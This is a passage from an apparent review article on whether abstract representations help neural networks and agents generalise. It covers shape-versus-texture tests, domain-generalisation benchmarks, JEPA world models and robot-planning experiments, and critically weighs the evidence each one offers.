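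Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the problem of bins by using hidden units that are either on or off. A layer of ten such units has only 1,024 possible patterns, few enough to estimate the information reliably from 10,000 test images. In wider layers, nearly every image can have its own pattern, and the estimate then reflects the number of images more than the network. Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks on four datasets. Late compression was common, and one network trained on handwritten digits had almost collapsed to ten patterns, one for each digit. But networks with more compressed representations did not consistently generalise better. The relationship changed with the task, the network's design and the penalty on its weights.

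Transfer depends on how a code arranges information, so it can't be explained by I(X; T), which measures only the amount. The separate and shared codes for coloured squares and circles each carry two bits, because both identify all four items, but a shape decoder trained on red items works on blue ones only with the shared code. The pooled code carries only one bit, and the decoder transfers no better with it than with the shared code.

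### A bottleneck and unfamiliar systems

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict moving patterns. They simulated six systems whose states are points moving in three dimensions. Most were chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting point soon led to very different paths. In each run, they embedded the three dimensions in ten input signals at a random angle and added noise. They trained the network on three of the systems, then tested it on predicting the next step of the other three.

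The network's main part was a pool of 500 units with fixed random connections. When the output read directly from this pool, the network learned the training data but failed on new angles and on the new systems. It succeeded on both when the signals first passed through a trained bottleneck layer.

Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the bottleneck is necessary for generalisation in this task. But adding it also gave the network a layer that could learn a representation, because without it training changed only the output weights. Their results for different widths suggest that the benefit comes mainly from having a layer that learns, rather than from its narrowness. Predictions were best with ten units in the bottleneck, the same as the number of inputs, and worse with three, the number of underlying dimensions. Widening it beyond ten units increased the error only slightly. Activity in the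 layer still came to occupy about three dimensions, so the network found the compact description without a layer narrow enough to force it.

Rajpal and Goodman also measured causal emergence, which compares how well a three-dimensional summary of the network predicts its own next state against the total of what the 500 units predict separately. Causal emergence first fell during training and then rose, while the prediction error fell throughout. Networks whose summary better predicted its own next state, relative to what was possible for the system, made smaller errors. This is a correlation, and they say it is unclear whether emergence is necessary for generalisation. They also leave open whether a network could generalise this way without a compressed representation.

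In all of these networks, the form of a representation depends on the tasks and the data, and the benefit researchers have measured is transfer. A network with a separate code for every combination of variable values can be just as accurate on tasks it has already practised. An agent therefore gains from abstraction to the extent that it keeps meeting new cases and tasks that depend on the same variables, as researchers ensured in most of these experiments.

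## Tests of neural networks on unfamiliar kinds of input

In most collections of photographs, several properties predict the right answer about equally well, and a network can learn any of them. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so a network trained to tell them apart can learn the animals' shapes or take the shortcut of learning the backgrounds. The invented figures below compare two such networks on a test in which 95 per cent of the animals stand on their usual background.

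| Network relies on | Usual background | Unusual background | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 99% | 10% | 94.6% |
| Animal | 93% | 93% | 93.0% |

The first network has the higher average, although it gets nine out of ten unusual photographs wrong. It would score higher on any test with fewer than about 7 per cent unusual photographs. Ordinary training would also favour this network, because such training reduces the average error. But on a test with equal numbers of usual and unusual photographs, its average would fall to 54.5 per cent, while the other network's would stay at 93 per cent.

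The first network does group its inputs, since it gives the same answer to thousands of different photographs, but its category is "on grass" instead of "cow". To find such a failure, researchers have to report accuracy separately for unusual cases, or make pictures in which the shortcut and the intended property lead to different answers.

### Texture and shape

In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues used the second method. They made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, and recorded which of the two people and networks named. According to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, the test has 1,280 such pictures in 16 categories. The shape bias is

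n_s / (n_s + n_t),

where n_s counts the answers that match the shape and n_t those that match the texture. People mostly named the shape. Networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, mostly named the texture. ResNet-50, a standard image network, does so on 70 to 80 per cent of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

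Geirhos and colleagues argued that a stronger shape bias makes networks more accurate and robust. Researchers have since found several ways to produce one, so a preference for texture is not built into neural networks. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape in networks that were guided by language during training. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a marked shift after changing the order and quality of the training images.

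It is less clear how strong the preference was in the first place. Kim and colleagues found that even people have trouble recognising many of the pictures. In one, a keyboard's shape has almost disappeared under elephant skin. When they asked people to identify the textures, agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

The shape bias also leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. When standard ImageNet networks could choose any of their usual labels, their answers matched the shape on 4 per cent of pictures and the texture on 21 per cent. When only the test's own categories counted, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent. The shape bias calculated from these averages would rise from 0.16 to 0.40, though the networks and pictures are the same.

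Changing the test alone can also raise the score. *Visual Anagrams* describes a version of the test that removes the misleading texture from the background and leaves it only on the object. This raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on restyled images did on the original test.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with 6,000 images that present shape or texture in a purer form. Each image's score is one divided by the rank of the correct label among the network's guesses, so a correct first guess scores 1 and a correct fourth guess scores 0.25. The average scores for shape and for texture measure how well the network uses each. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test but 0.49 on the new one, which is almost no preference. However, the new test mainly measures whether a network can use each cue on its own, and a network that uses both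 well could still follow texture whenever they disagree.

Kim and colleagues also tested larger models with much broader training. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images from the web with their captions, and DINOv2 learns from images without captions. All three DINOv2 models favoured shape over texture on both tests. All three OpenCLIP models favoured shape on the new test, but only one clearly did on the old one. The results do not establish whether the multimodal systems of 2026, which are newer and larger but still make perceptual errors, also favour shape. Among the models tested, those that were more accurate on ordinary photographs also tended to make better use of both shape and texture. This makes sense because texture, such as a zebra's stripes, often helps to recognise an animal or object, and is a shortcut only where it stops predicting the category.

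### Training on some domains and testing on another

Domain-generalisation benchmarks test networks on a wider range of changes between training and use than texture alone. They divide images into domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Researchers train a network on all the domains but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each domain.

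Many researchers have tried to make networks insensitive to the domain. CORAL penalises a network when the mean and covariance of its internal features differ between domains. DANN trains a second network to predict the domain from the features, and trains the first to produce features that make this prediction fail. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to find features for which the same classifier is best in every training domain. Ordinary training pools the images from all the domains and minimises the average error.

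By 2020 many papers had reported that such methods worked better than ordinary training, but they used different networks and tuned them differently. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine methods under the same conditions on DomainBed, a set of seven benchmarks. They tried each method with 20 random settings for each test domain and chose among the settings using held-out images from the training domains. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks. Ordinary training averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy. The best of the other eight methods, CORAL, averaged 67.2 per cent, and the worst averaged 65.5.

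One reason may be that a feature can be the same in every training domain and still be a shortcut. If cows stand on grass in photographs, paintings and cartoons, matching features across these domains does not stop the network from using the grass to recognize cows.

Choosing the right network is also difficult. One of the seven benchmarks uses handwritten digits whose colour predicts the answer differently in each domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using the training domains, IRM scored 51.8 per cent on it, barely better than guessing between the two answers. When they chose settings using images from the test domain, it scored 70.2, against 58.5 for ordinary training. IRM could therefore produce a network that relied less on colour, but they could not identify that network by its accuracy on the training domains, and neither could someone who does not know how the new domain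 will differ.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) notes that later researchers also found ordinary training hard to beat on WILDS, another collection of benchmarks, and in federated learning, where the data stay on many separate devices. The largest recent comparison also covers video, sound, text and vibration. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks and conclude that specialised methods bring only marginal gains, but some gains were larger. In judging whether people on video sound positive or negative, the best method scored 66.6 per cent and ordinary training 65.6. In recognising actions in unfamiliar kitchens, the best method gained four to six points, and in diagnosing faulty motors it scored 78.2 per cent against 69.9.

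No method was reliably best. The one that usually did best in the kitchens came last on the motors, slightly below ordinary training. All the methods did far worse on the motors than a network trained on the test domain, which scored 99.9 per cent. The sensors had therefore picked up enough information to identify the faults, but the other networks had not learned to use it in a way that worked under new operating conditions.

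Most current methods start from a model like CLIP, which has learned from hundreds of millions of images. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) asked how much of these methods' success comes from this earlier training. Before any further training, they measured how closely the model's code for each test image matched its code for the correct label. They then compared accuracy on well-matched and poorly matched images from five of the DomainBed benchmarks.

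| Further training | All images | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Includes the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary training on the benchmark's own images made the model worse on the new domain, and forcing the features to match across domains did not help. CLIPood, the method that did best on all images, keeps the model's weights and outputs close to their original values. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that successful methods exploit what the model has already learned instead of learning new general features. That is a little too strong, since on poorly matched images CLIPood also scored nine points higher than the model with no further training. But it scored 19 points below a model trained on the test domain on these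 images, compared with six points below on the well-matched ones.

### Which categories people and networks confuse

Two systems can be equally accurate and still group things differently, and their mistakes can reveal this. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) compared the mistakes people and networks made on the same 16 categories of photograph. The photographs were altered in 12 ways, including noise, rotation and loss of contrast. The human data came from about 83,000 trials.

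The team looked for confusions that go mostly one way. Suppose someone calls 6 per cent of cats dogs and 2 per cent of dogs cats. The difference for this pair is 0.04. With 16 categories there are 120 pairs, and two measures summarise them:

- Breadth is the share of pairs in which the two rates differ at all.
- Strength is the average difference among those pairs.

People's one-way confusions were spread over about 85 pairs (a breadth of 0.712) but were weak (a strength of 0.042). The networks had them in only about 64 pairs (0.535), but more than three times as strongly (0.141). For example, ResNet-152 often mistook other things for dogs or keyboards when the pictures were noisy, and for bottles, chairs or clocks when only fine detail remained.

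The difference in strength is better established than the difference in breadth. Breadth includes even the smallest difference between two rates, and more trials reveal more of these small differences. When Caglar and colleagues reduced the pooled human data to the number of trials one person completed, their breadth fell to 0.33. But each person's strength was between 0.024 and 0.043, whereas standard networks and most of those trained on distorted images ranged from 0.121 to 0.154.

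Networks trained on a single kind of distortion or on a mixture of noises had one-way confusions even weaker than people's, with strengths of 0.030 and 0.025, but the breadth of these confusions stayed at 0.503 and 0.583. A single overall measure of asymmetry would have made these networks look similar to people. Fifteen newer networks, including CLIP and other transformers, also had fewer and stronger one-way confusions than people, though in this comparison the people had about four times as many trials per category.

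Caglar and colleagues then used rate-distortion theory, much as Sims did, to infer from each table of confusions how heavily each mistake would have to be penalised for those confusions to be efficient. This gave a curve of information against error for each system. They summarised each curve by its typical slope, how much the slope varies, and the area under the curve. A larger area means the system keeps more information at a given level of error.

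Among networks trained on distorted images, those with more asymmetry tended to have a smaller area (rank correlation −0.73), mostly because less accurate networks had both. After accuracy was controlled for, the relationship reversed in these networks and was not reliable in people or in any of the other networks in the main comparison. The evidence that the pattern of confusions itself matters comes from simulations with matched accuracy, in which adding many weak one-way confusions increased the area and adding a few strong ones reduced it. The simulations show that the pattern could affect the area, but not that it explains how real networks generalise.

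The results show that networks can divide up the same pictures differently from people, but not that this is a disadvantage, because the networks with specialised training and the newer transformers were more accurate than people on these tests.

### Missing categories or missing data

One explanation for the failures is that networks lack the right categories. On this view, a network that really had the category "dog" would recognise a dog in a sketch as well as in a photograph. The other explanation is that networks mostly lack data, and that broad, large-scale training fixes most failures without any special mechanism for abstraction.

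CLIP recognised sketches and paintings far better than earlier networks, which seemed to support the second reading, but its training images already included many of both. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues sorted a large collection of web images into photographs and "renditions", such as drawings, paintings and clip art. They trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images and tested each version on both kinds.

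| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On most sets of renditions, such as drawings, a network trained only on photographs was about 40 per cent as accurate as one trained on random web images, which include both photographs and renditions. This ratio barely changed as the number of training images grew from 4 million to 57 million. The result is strong evidence against the idea that seeing enough photographs gives a network a category that also covers drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web images creates only an illusion of generalising to new domains.

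The same experiment also supports the second reading. Adding renditions to the training data, without changing the network or the training method, more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. The network trained only on photographs still scored 17.8 per cent on renditions, far above chance for a test with hundreds of categories, and networks that had seen more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Training on photographs had therefore taught the networks something that drawings and photographs share, though not enough to recognise most drawings.

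Testing whether broad training also helps with truly new kinds of images requires images that are rare even on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) created six artificial distortions for this purpose in *LAION-C*. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 image models and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 categories. The best models matched or beat the best people, although people had usually done better on earlier tests of this kind.

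This is the best evidence that broad training does more than make test images familiar, but it is limited because only the distortions were new. The objects were everyday ones, and the undistorted pictures came from ImageNet, on which many of the models had trained. Li and colleagues also deliberately included distortions that people find difficult. Two chatbots of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had trouble with the images too.

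The second reading is mostly right about special mechanisms, since forcing features to be the same across domains has rarely helped much, while broader data often has. But successful networks may still use abstraction. Johnston and Fusi's networks formed abstract representations just by learning enough related tasks. Broad data may have a similar effect, by including so many backgrounds and styles that shortcuts no longer predict the answer.

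The first reading is more convincing where broad data do not cover the case. One of the DomainBed benchmarks uses photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and each domain is a camera location. On the photographs that Teterwak and colleagues classed as poorly matched, the best method scored 24.9 per cent, while a model also trained on photographs from the test location scored 83.2 per cent. The networks without that extra training had seen many of the same animals in other places, but what they learned mostly failed to transfer.

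An experiment could separate the two explanations more cleanly by leaving one domain, such as sketches, out of the training images. It would then train networks on more and more of the other domains, keeping the total number of images the same. If accuracy on sketches rises as paintings, cartoons, toys and sculptures are added, broad data are giving the network categories that transfer to new domains. If accuracy rises only when sketches are put back, the network is mainly learning each domain separately.

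## Simulated agents and robots: abstract states compared with raw observations

A network that labels photographs does not act on the labels, so its accuracy is only indirect evidence about whether good categories help an agent act. In a simulation, researchers can keep an agent's task, body and surroundings the same and change only how it represents its input. Robots allow nearly the same comparison in the real world, but with far fewer trials.

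### Foragers that learn categories or hear them

Cangelosi and Harnad (2002), in *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil*, simulated animals foraging among 40 mushrooms on a grid of 400 cells. Each mushroom may have a spotted top, a dark stalk, both or neither. A forager should eat mushrooms with spotted tops and mark the location of those with dark stalks. If a mushroom has both features, the forager should eat it, mark the location and return later, because more of the same kind will grow there. The mushrooms also vary in three other features that are irrelevant to these choices.

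Each forager has a small neural network. The network receives the direction of the nearest mushroom, that mushroom's five features and any call the forager hears, and it outputs movements, actions and calls.

1. A forager takes 2,000 actions in its first stage of life. A training program corrects it after each one, so it learns when to eat and when to mark.
2. The 20 most successful foragers out of 100 have five offspring each. The offspring inherit the weights their parent was born with, slightly mutated, and have to learn the categories again.
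3. After 200 generations, foragers get a second stage of life in which they learn to return to mushrooms with both features. "Toilers" see the features and learn by trial and error. "Thieves" don't see the features and hear only the calls for "eat" and "mark".

Over ten runs, the best thieves returned correctly to 54.7 mushrooms on average and the best toilers to 44.1. Cangelosi and Harnad then put 50 of each in one population, and the thieves replaced the toilers in fewer than ten generations. They suggest that language gave our ancestors the same advantage.

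This is weak evidence that categories beat raw signals, because toilers and thieves both learn categories. Toilers have to do the grouping themselves. Five two-valued features give 32 combinations, eight for each kind of mushroom, and toilers must discover that three of the features don't matter. Thieves hear the same call for every mushroom of a kind, so their input is already grouped. They would be expected to do better, but some other forager must have learned the categories first. Even the toilers don't start from a raw signal, since the designers gave them an input for "spotted top" instead of a picture of a mushroom.

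To test the thesis, a simulation would need another group that learned a separate response to each of the 32 combinations. A forager in this group would have to guess whenever it met a combination for the first time. If all combinations were equally common, it would have to meet about 130 mushrooms on average to see every combination at least once.

The thieves' advantage also depends on having enough food. Cangelosi and Harnad describe two student projects from 1997 in which mushrooms were sometimes scarce. When food was scarce, a forager could lose its mushroom by calling. Toilers did better than thieves under these conditions, and the foragers stayed silent. In further simulations with scarce food, foragers that called only to relatives did better than those that called to everyone.

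### Two designs for a world model

The foragers react to whatever is in front of them. An agent can also use a world model, a learned predictor of what will follow from an action, to compare actions before taking one. Some world models predict the whole next observation, such as every pixel of the next camera image. Others predict only the next latent state, a learned summary that is usually much smaller than the image. The best-known design of the second kind is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022.

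The argument for JEPA is that much of the detail in an image is unpredictable and useless. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field of grass. By predicting latent states instead of pixels, a model can keep the path of a moving object without having to predict the position of every blade.

Let x be the current observation, a the action and x⁺ the next observation. An encoder f turns each observation into a latent state, and a predictor g estimates the next latent state from the current one and the action. The basic JEPA loss, which training tries to reduce, is

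L = ‖g(f(x), a) − f(x⁺)‖².

A model that predicts observations usually has an encoder and a predictor too, but it adds a decoder h, which turns the predicted state back into an observation. Its loss is

L = ‖h(g(f(x), a)) − x⁺‖².

Both designs normally have a latent state. They differ in whether training rewards the model for getting every detail of x⁺ right or only the details that f keeps.

JEPA's loss has a flaw because the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target. If f gives the same state c for every observation and g always predicts c, the loss is zero. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) calls preventing this collapse a central design issue. Collapse is the extreme case of pooling, where the future is perfectly predictable because the encoder has removed every difference that could matter.

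Assran and colleagues prevent collapse with a second copy of the encoder, which produces the targets. The copy's weights are a running average of the first encoder's weights, so they change more slowly, and training never adjusts them directly to reduce the error. This works in practice, but a collapsed model could still reach zero loss, the lowest possible.

Another remedy is to change the loss. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, add the term

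[g(f(x), a) · f(x′)]²,

where x′ is an observation drawn at random, unrelated to x. Suppose that every latent state is a vector of length 1. If the encoder collapses, the predicted state always equals f(x′), and the term is 1. If there are instead ten equally likely next states, all at right angles to one another, the two vectors match one time in ten and the term averages 0.1. Spreading the states out therefore lowers the loss. The number of directions at right angles to one another can't exceed the number of dimensions in the latent state, so a small state forces the encoder to merge some cases.

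### How large the latent state should be

Cui and colleagues used this loss to work out how the size of the latent state affects planning. They measure planning by its regret, which is the probability of reaching the goal with the best possible actions minus the probability with the actions the model chose. For a single step, and leaving out a constant that doesn't depend on the state's size or the amount of data, their result has the form

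regret ≤ C √(A + S).

A is the approximation error, which would remain even with unlimited data because the latent state is too small. S is the sample error, which comes from the limited number of examples.

To calculate A, imagine a table that records how often each observation follows each other one under a given action. After suitable scaling, mathematicians can break the table down into separate patterns whose strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, called singular values, run from strongest to weakest. A latent state with k dimensions can capture at most the k strongest patterns, so

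A = σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …

A larger k reduces A but increases S, because there are more numbers to learn from the same data. Predicting raw observations is the limiting case, where the encoder changes nothing, A is zero and S is as large as possible. This is the bias-variance trade-off again, with the number of latent dimensions in place of the width of a category.

Suppose a robot can be in ten situations, and the trees behind it show one of 1,000 leaf patterns at random, so its camera can capture 10,000 different images. The random leaves don't help predict what comes next, so the table has at most ten nonzero singular values. A ten-dimensional latent state makes A zero, as raw prediction does, but has a far smaller S. A state with only five dimensions might merge situations that call for different actions.

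The theorem gives only an upper limit on regret. A model with a higher limit may still do as well, so the theorem does not prove that raw prediction is worse. The version for plans of several steps multiplies the limit by the number of steps and assumes that an action taken after a given observation always leads to the same next observation, which rules out random leaves. Under that assumption, every singular value is either 1 or 0, so A is at least 1 and the limit on regret is above 1, unless the latent state has a dimension for every possible next observation. Regret is a difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1, so this version gives no support for compression in longer plans.

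### The point-mass experiment

Cui and colleagues also compared the two designs in a simulation in which a point moves across a plane and the agent's actions change its velocity. The agent observes the position and velocity only indirectly, through a longer list of numbers. Some of these reflect the point's true state, some are redundant distortions of it, and some are pure noise.

Both models had the same kind of encoder and predictor and learned to predict three steps ahead. One learned to match the next latent state, and the other to reconstruct the next observation. The agent planned a few actions, took the first, observed the result and planned again. It succeeded if it got within 0.08 of the goal.

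| Decisions needed to reach the goal | Success rates |
|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | Nearly perfect for both models |
| 10 | Reconstruction better at low noise, the two comparable at higher noise |
| 15 or 20 | Close at low noise, latent prediction better at higher noise |
| 25 | Reconstruction falls sharply, latent prediction clearly better at most noise levels |

The latent model was no better on easy tasks, and sometimes worse. It did better when the agent had to make many decisions, which supports the view that the advantage of abstraction depends on the task.

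The effect of noise is weaker evidence than it appears. Cui and colleagues use "noise level" to mean the weight that the reconstruction loss gives to the noisy inputs. Raising it makes the reconstruction model's training focus more on unpredictable numbers, while the latent model's loss has no such weight. The result for 25 decisions is better evidence because it holds at most noise levels. But the experiment does not test the trade-off in the theorem, since the reconstruction model also compressed its input and the team did not compare latent states of different sizes.

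The extra term in the loss at least seems harmless. Cui and colleagues added it to LeWorldModel, an existing JEPA model that learns from pixels, and tested it on three control tasks, with 150 attempts at each. The modified model succeeded in 91.3, 69.3 and 85.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 90.7, 66.7 and 84.7 per cent for the original, a difference of one, four and one successes.

### Planning with a robot arm

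The most striking figures in favour of latent prediction come from experiments with robots. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, without any data about actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with data on the arm's movements. Because the encoder was frozen, its representations could not collapse at this stage.

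The robot receives a picture of the goal, such as a cup in its gripper, and chooses each action in four steps.

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal picture into latent states.
2. The planner samples 800 possible actions, and the predictor estimates the latent state that would follow each.
3. The planner keeps the actions whose predicted states are closest to the goal state and samples new ones around them. It does this for ten rounds.
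4. The robot carries out the resulting action, takes a new image and starts again.

The team compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a video-generating model they had trained further on the same robot recordings. V-JEPA 2-AC took about 16 seconds to choose an action, while Cosmos took about four minutes. Moving an object to a new place took up to 18 actions, so planning could take about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos. The success rates come from ten trials of each task in one laboratory.

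| Task | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 0% | 50% |

Cosmos considered only 80 actions per round, so the difference in speed is even larger than the difference in times. V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated about 500 possible actions per second, while Cosmos evaluated about three.

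However, the two systems differed in much more than what they predicted.

- Cosmos has 7 billion adjustable numbers (parameters). V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor has about 300 million, and its encoder about a billion.
- Cosmos had learned from 20 million hours of video, about twenty times as much as V-JEPA 2.
- Cosmos generates video by diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it over many steps. V-JEPA 2-AC makes each prediction in one pass.
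- V-JEPA 2-AC searched through ten times as many actions, so some of its success may come from better search.

Cosmos generates a compressed code rather than raw pixels. A decoder can turn this code into video, but the planner compared predictions with the goal in the code itself. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of learned summary, only one of which was trained to allow reconstruction. Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier report of using Cosmos to control a robot, so other researchers may find better ways to do it.

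*LaLa-World* (2026) removes several of these differences by comparing a latent model and a generative model that were trained on the same robot movements, images and video, and that planned under matched conditions. The latent model planned better and needed less computation for both training and planning. Using five denoising steps per prediction improved the generative model but made planning slower. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with Cosmos that leaving out visual detail helps a planner, but it still doesn't involve an agent without abstraction.

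Assran and colleagues also tested Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded movements, which produces an action from the camera image and goal picture without predicting anything. Across two laboratories, it placed the cup correctly in 15 per cent of trials and the box in 10 per cent, compared with 80 and 65 per cent for V-JEPA 2-AC. But Octo also builds internal summaries of the camera image, so its failures could reflect a lack of planning as easily as a lack of abstraction.

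### A reconstruction model that beats JEPA

Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, questioned whether reconstruction deserves the blame for such failures. They simulated a system whose true state is four numbers, s, that rotate steadily with a little randomness. Four other numbers, d, drift independently and act as a distraction, like a television playing in the corner of a room. The model observes 20 numbers:

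x = Cs + σDd + e.

C and D are fixed mixing tables, e is random noise, and σ sets the strength of the distraction. Each model had to compress x into a few numbers. Potapov and colleagues then measured how well a linear decoder could recover s from those numbers.

In the first comparison, JEPA kept a high score at every level of distraction, while the score of a variational autoencoder, a standard model trained to reconstruct its input, fell to about zero. But only JEPA had learned to predict the next moment. When the autoencoder also had to predict the next observation, it typically scored between 10 and 20 per cent. Compressing the 20 numbers with random weights worked better than either version of the autoencoder, which suggests that reconstruction led the model to encode the wrong information.

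Potapov and colleagues found the reason using principal component analysis, a classical method that finds the directions in which data vary most. When the distraction was strong, the first four components described the distraction, and the next four described the true state better than JEPA did. An autoencoder limited to four numbers had therefore used them to encode the distraction, which made up most of the input. A model with eight numbers could still easily capture the true state.

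They then built an autoencoder with a larger code. It used the whole code for reconstruction, and an added gate learned to select the four most predictable components. This model stayed accurate as the distraction grew and matched or beat JEPA. It had some trouble when there was no distraction, because a component that is always zero is perfectly predictable.

The experiment shows that reconstruction doesn't always produce bad representations. It doesn't show that reconstruction is better in general, because the simulation is entirely linear, results varied a lot between runs, no agent acted on what the models learned, and the designers set the number of components the gate selected. It also doesn't show that raw signals are better than abstract states, because the best-performing model still selects a four-number summary and predicts from that alone.

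Both JEPA and the gated model rely on the true state being easier to predict than the distraction. In this simulation, each distracting number keeps nine-tenths of its value from one moment to the next, so about 81 per cent of its variance is predictable. If the distraction were more regular than the true state, both models would probably learn the distraction. A robot in a room with a ticking clock could use part of its latent state to represent the clock, which is irrelevant to its task.

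### Agents and video models that predict pixels

Some of the most successful agents have learned partly by reconstructing images. The Dreamer agents compress each image into a latent state, predict how that state will change, and learn what to do from these predictions. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second version reached human level on Atari video games. The third learned stably in more than 150 environments without anyone adjusting its settings, and a related system learned on a real robot. Reconstruction evidently did not prevent these agents from forming useful states. They also predict the future in the latent space, so they are not examples of acting on raw observations.

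Other successful agents don't reconstruct their observations. MuZero, a game-playing program, predicts only what its planner needs, such as the value of a position. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) places all these systems on one scale, from faithful copies of the observation to summaries that keep only what affects decisions. Kim argues that reconstruction can help when a task depends on exact geometry, but is a disadvantage when a model with limited capacity uses it on details that don't affect action.

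Models that generate video come closest to predicting raw observations, although many of them also use compressed codes. Genie, one such model, learned the possible actions from unlabelled internet videos and can generate two-dimensional game worlds that respond to a player. Wang, Deng and colleagues surveyed 200 papers and concluded that such models can already replace conventional simulators for some purposes. But in the generated videos, objects appear or vanish without cause, shapes drift over long sequences, collisions look wrong, and the same action can have different effects at different times. An agent that planned with such a model could easily choose an action that works only in the generated video.

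Latent models also become less accurate as they predict further ahead, and their mistakes are harder to see. A person can watch a generated video and notice that a cup has disappeared. V-JEPA 2 has no decoder, so nobody can inspect its predictions this way.

Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, investigated what V-JEPA 2's states contain by sorting them into eight groups and checking whether different kinds of action fell into different groups. The kinds of action differed only slightly in which groups they fell into. Knowing the group gave between 0.036 and 0.117 bits of information about the kind of action, whereas telling two equally common kinds apart takes 1 bit. Liu concludes that actions share a common core and differ by degree. Eight groups may be too coarse to reveal finer categories, since a classifier trained on V-JEPA 2's states identified actions correctly 77.3 per cent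 of the time on a standard test. Even so, an abstract state evidently need not divide the world into clearly separate categories to be useful.

### Accurate predictions and bad plans

A latent state can also be good for prediction but bad for choosing actions. Kim distinguishes predictive sufficiency, keeping enough information to forecast observations, from control sufficiency, keeping enough to choose well. For example, two berries may look the same now and for the next hour, but one is poisonous. A model that merges them predicts the next hour of images perfectly, but a bird using it can't tell which berry to eat. Conversely, a state that records only "edible" or "poisonous" is enough for deciding what to eat, but not for drawing the bush.

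*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) explains why a low average error is not enough. A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. Let ε be the largest gap between predicted and true cost for any plan it considers, p the plan it picks and p* the best plan. Then

true cost of p ≤ predicted cost of p + ε ≤ predicted cost of p* + ε ≤ true cost of p* + 2ε.

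The middle step holds because the planner picked p for having the lowest predicted cost. The chosen plan is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one. This bound depends on the worst error, which can be large even if the average error is tiny. If a model predicts the costs of 999 plans exactly but assigns zero cost to another plan that would knock the cup off the table, the planner will choose that plan. Such errors are most likely where an action would take the robot into situations unlike those in its training data.

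*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) argues that the arrangement of the latent states matters too. V-JEPA 2-AC selects actions whose predicted state is close to the goal state. If a wall stands between the gripper and the cup, the current and goal images may be very similar, and so may their latent states, even though the gripper has to go a long way round. A planner that looks only one step ahead would push the gripper against the wall. Assran and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving the robot intermediate goals. To pick up and place an object, the robot first received a picture of the object in the gripper, then one of the object near its destination, and then the final goal.

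These failures show that abstraction alone doesn't give an agent an advantage. An abstract state can be compact and highly predictable and still merge the cases that the agent most needs to tell apart.

### Built-in and learned abstractions

The best-known argument against abstraction in artificial intelligence is about abstractions supplied by researchers rather than those learned by programs. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of research and observed that researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power, mainly search and learning, later did better. In chess, programs that searched deeply beat programs built around human knowledge of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook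 systems based on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, trained networks replaced features that people had designed by hand.

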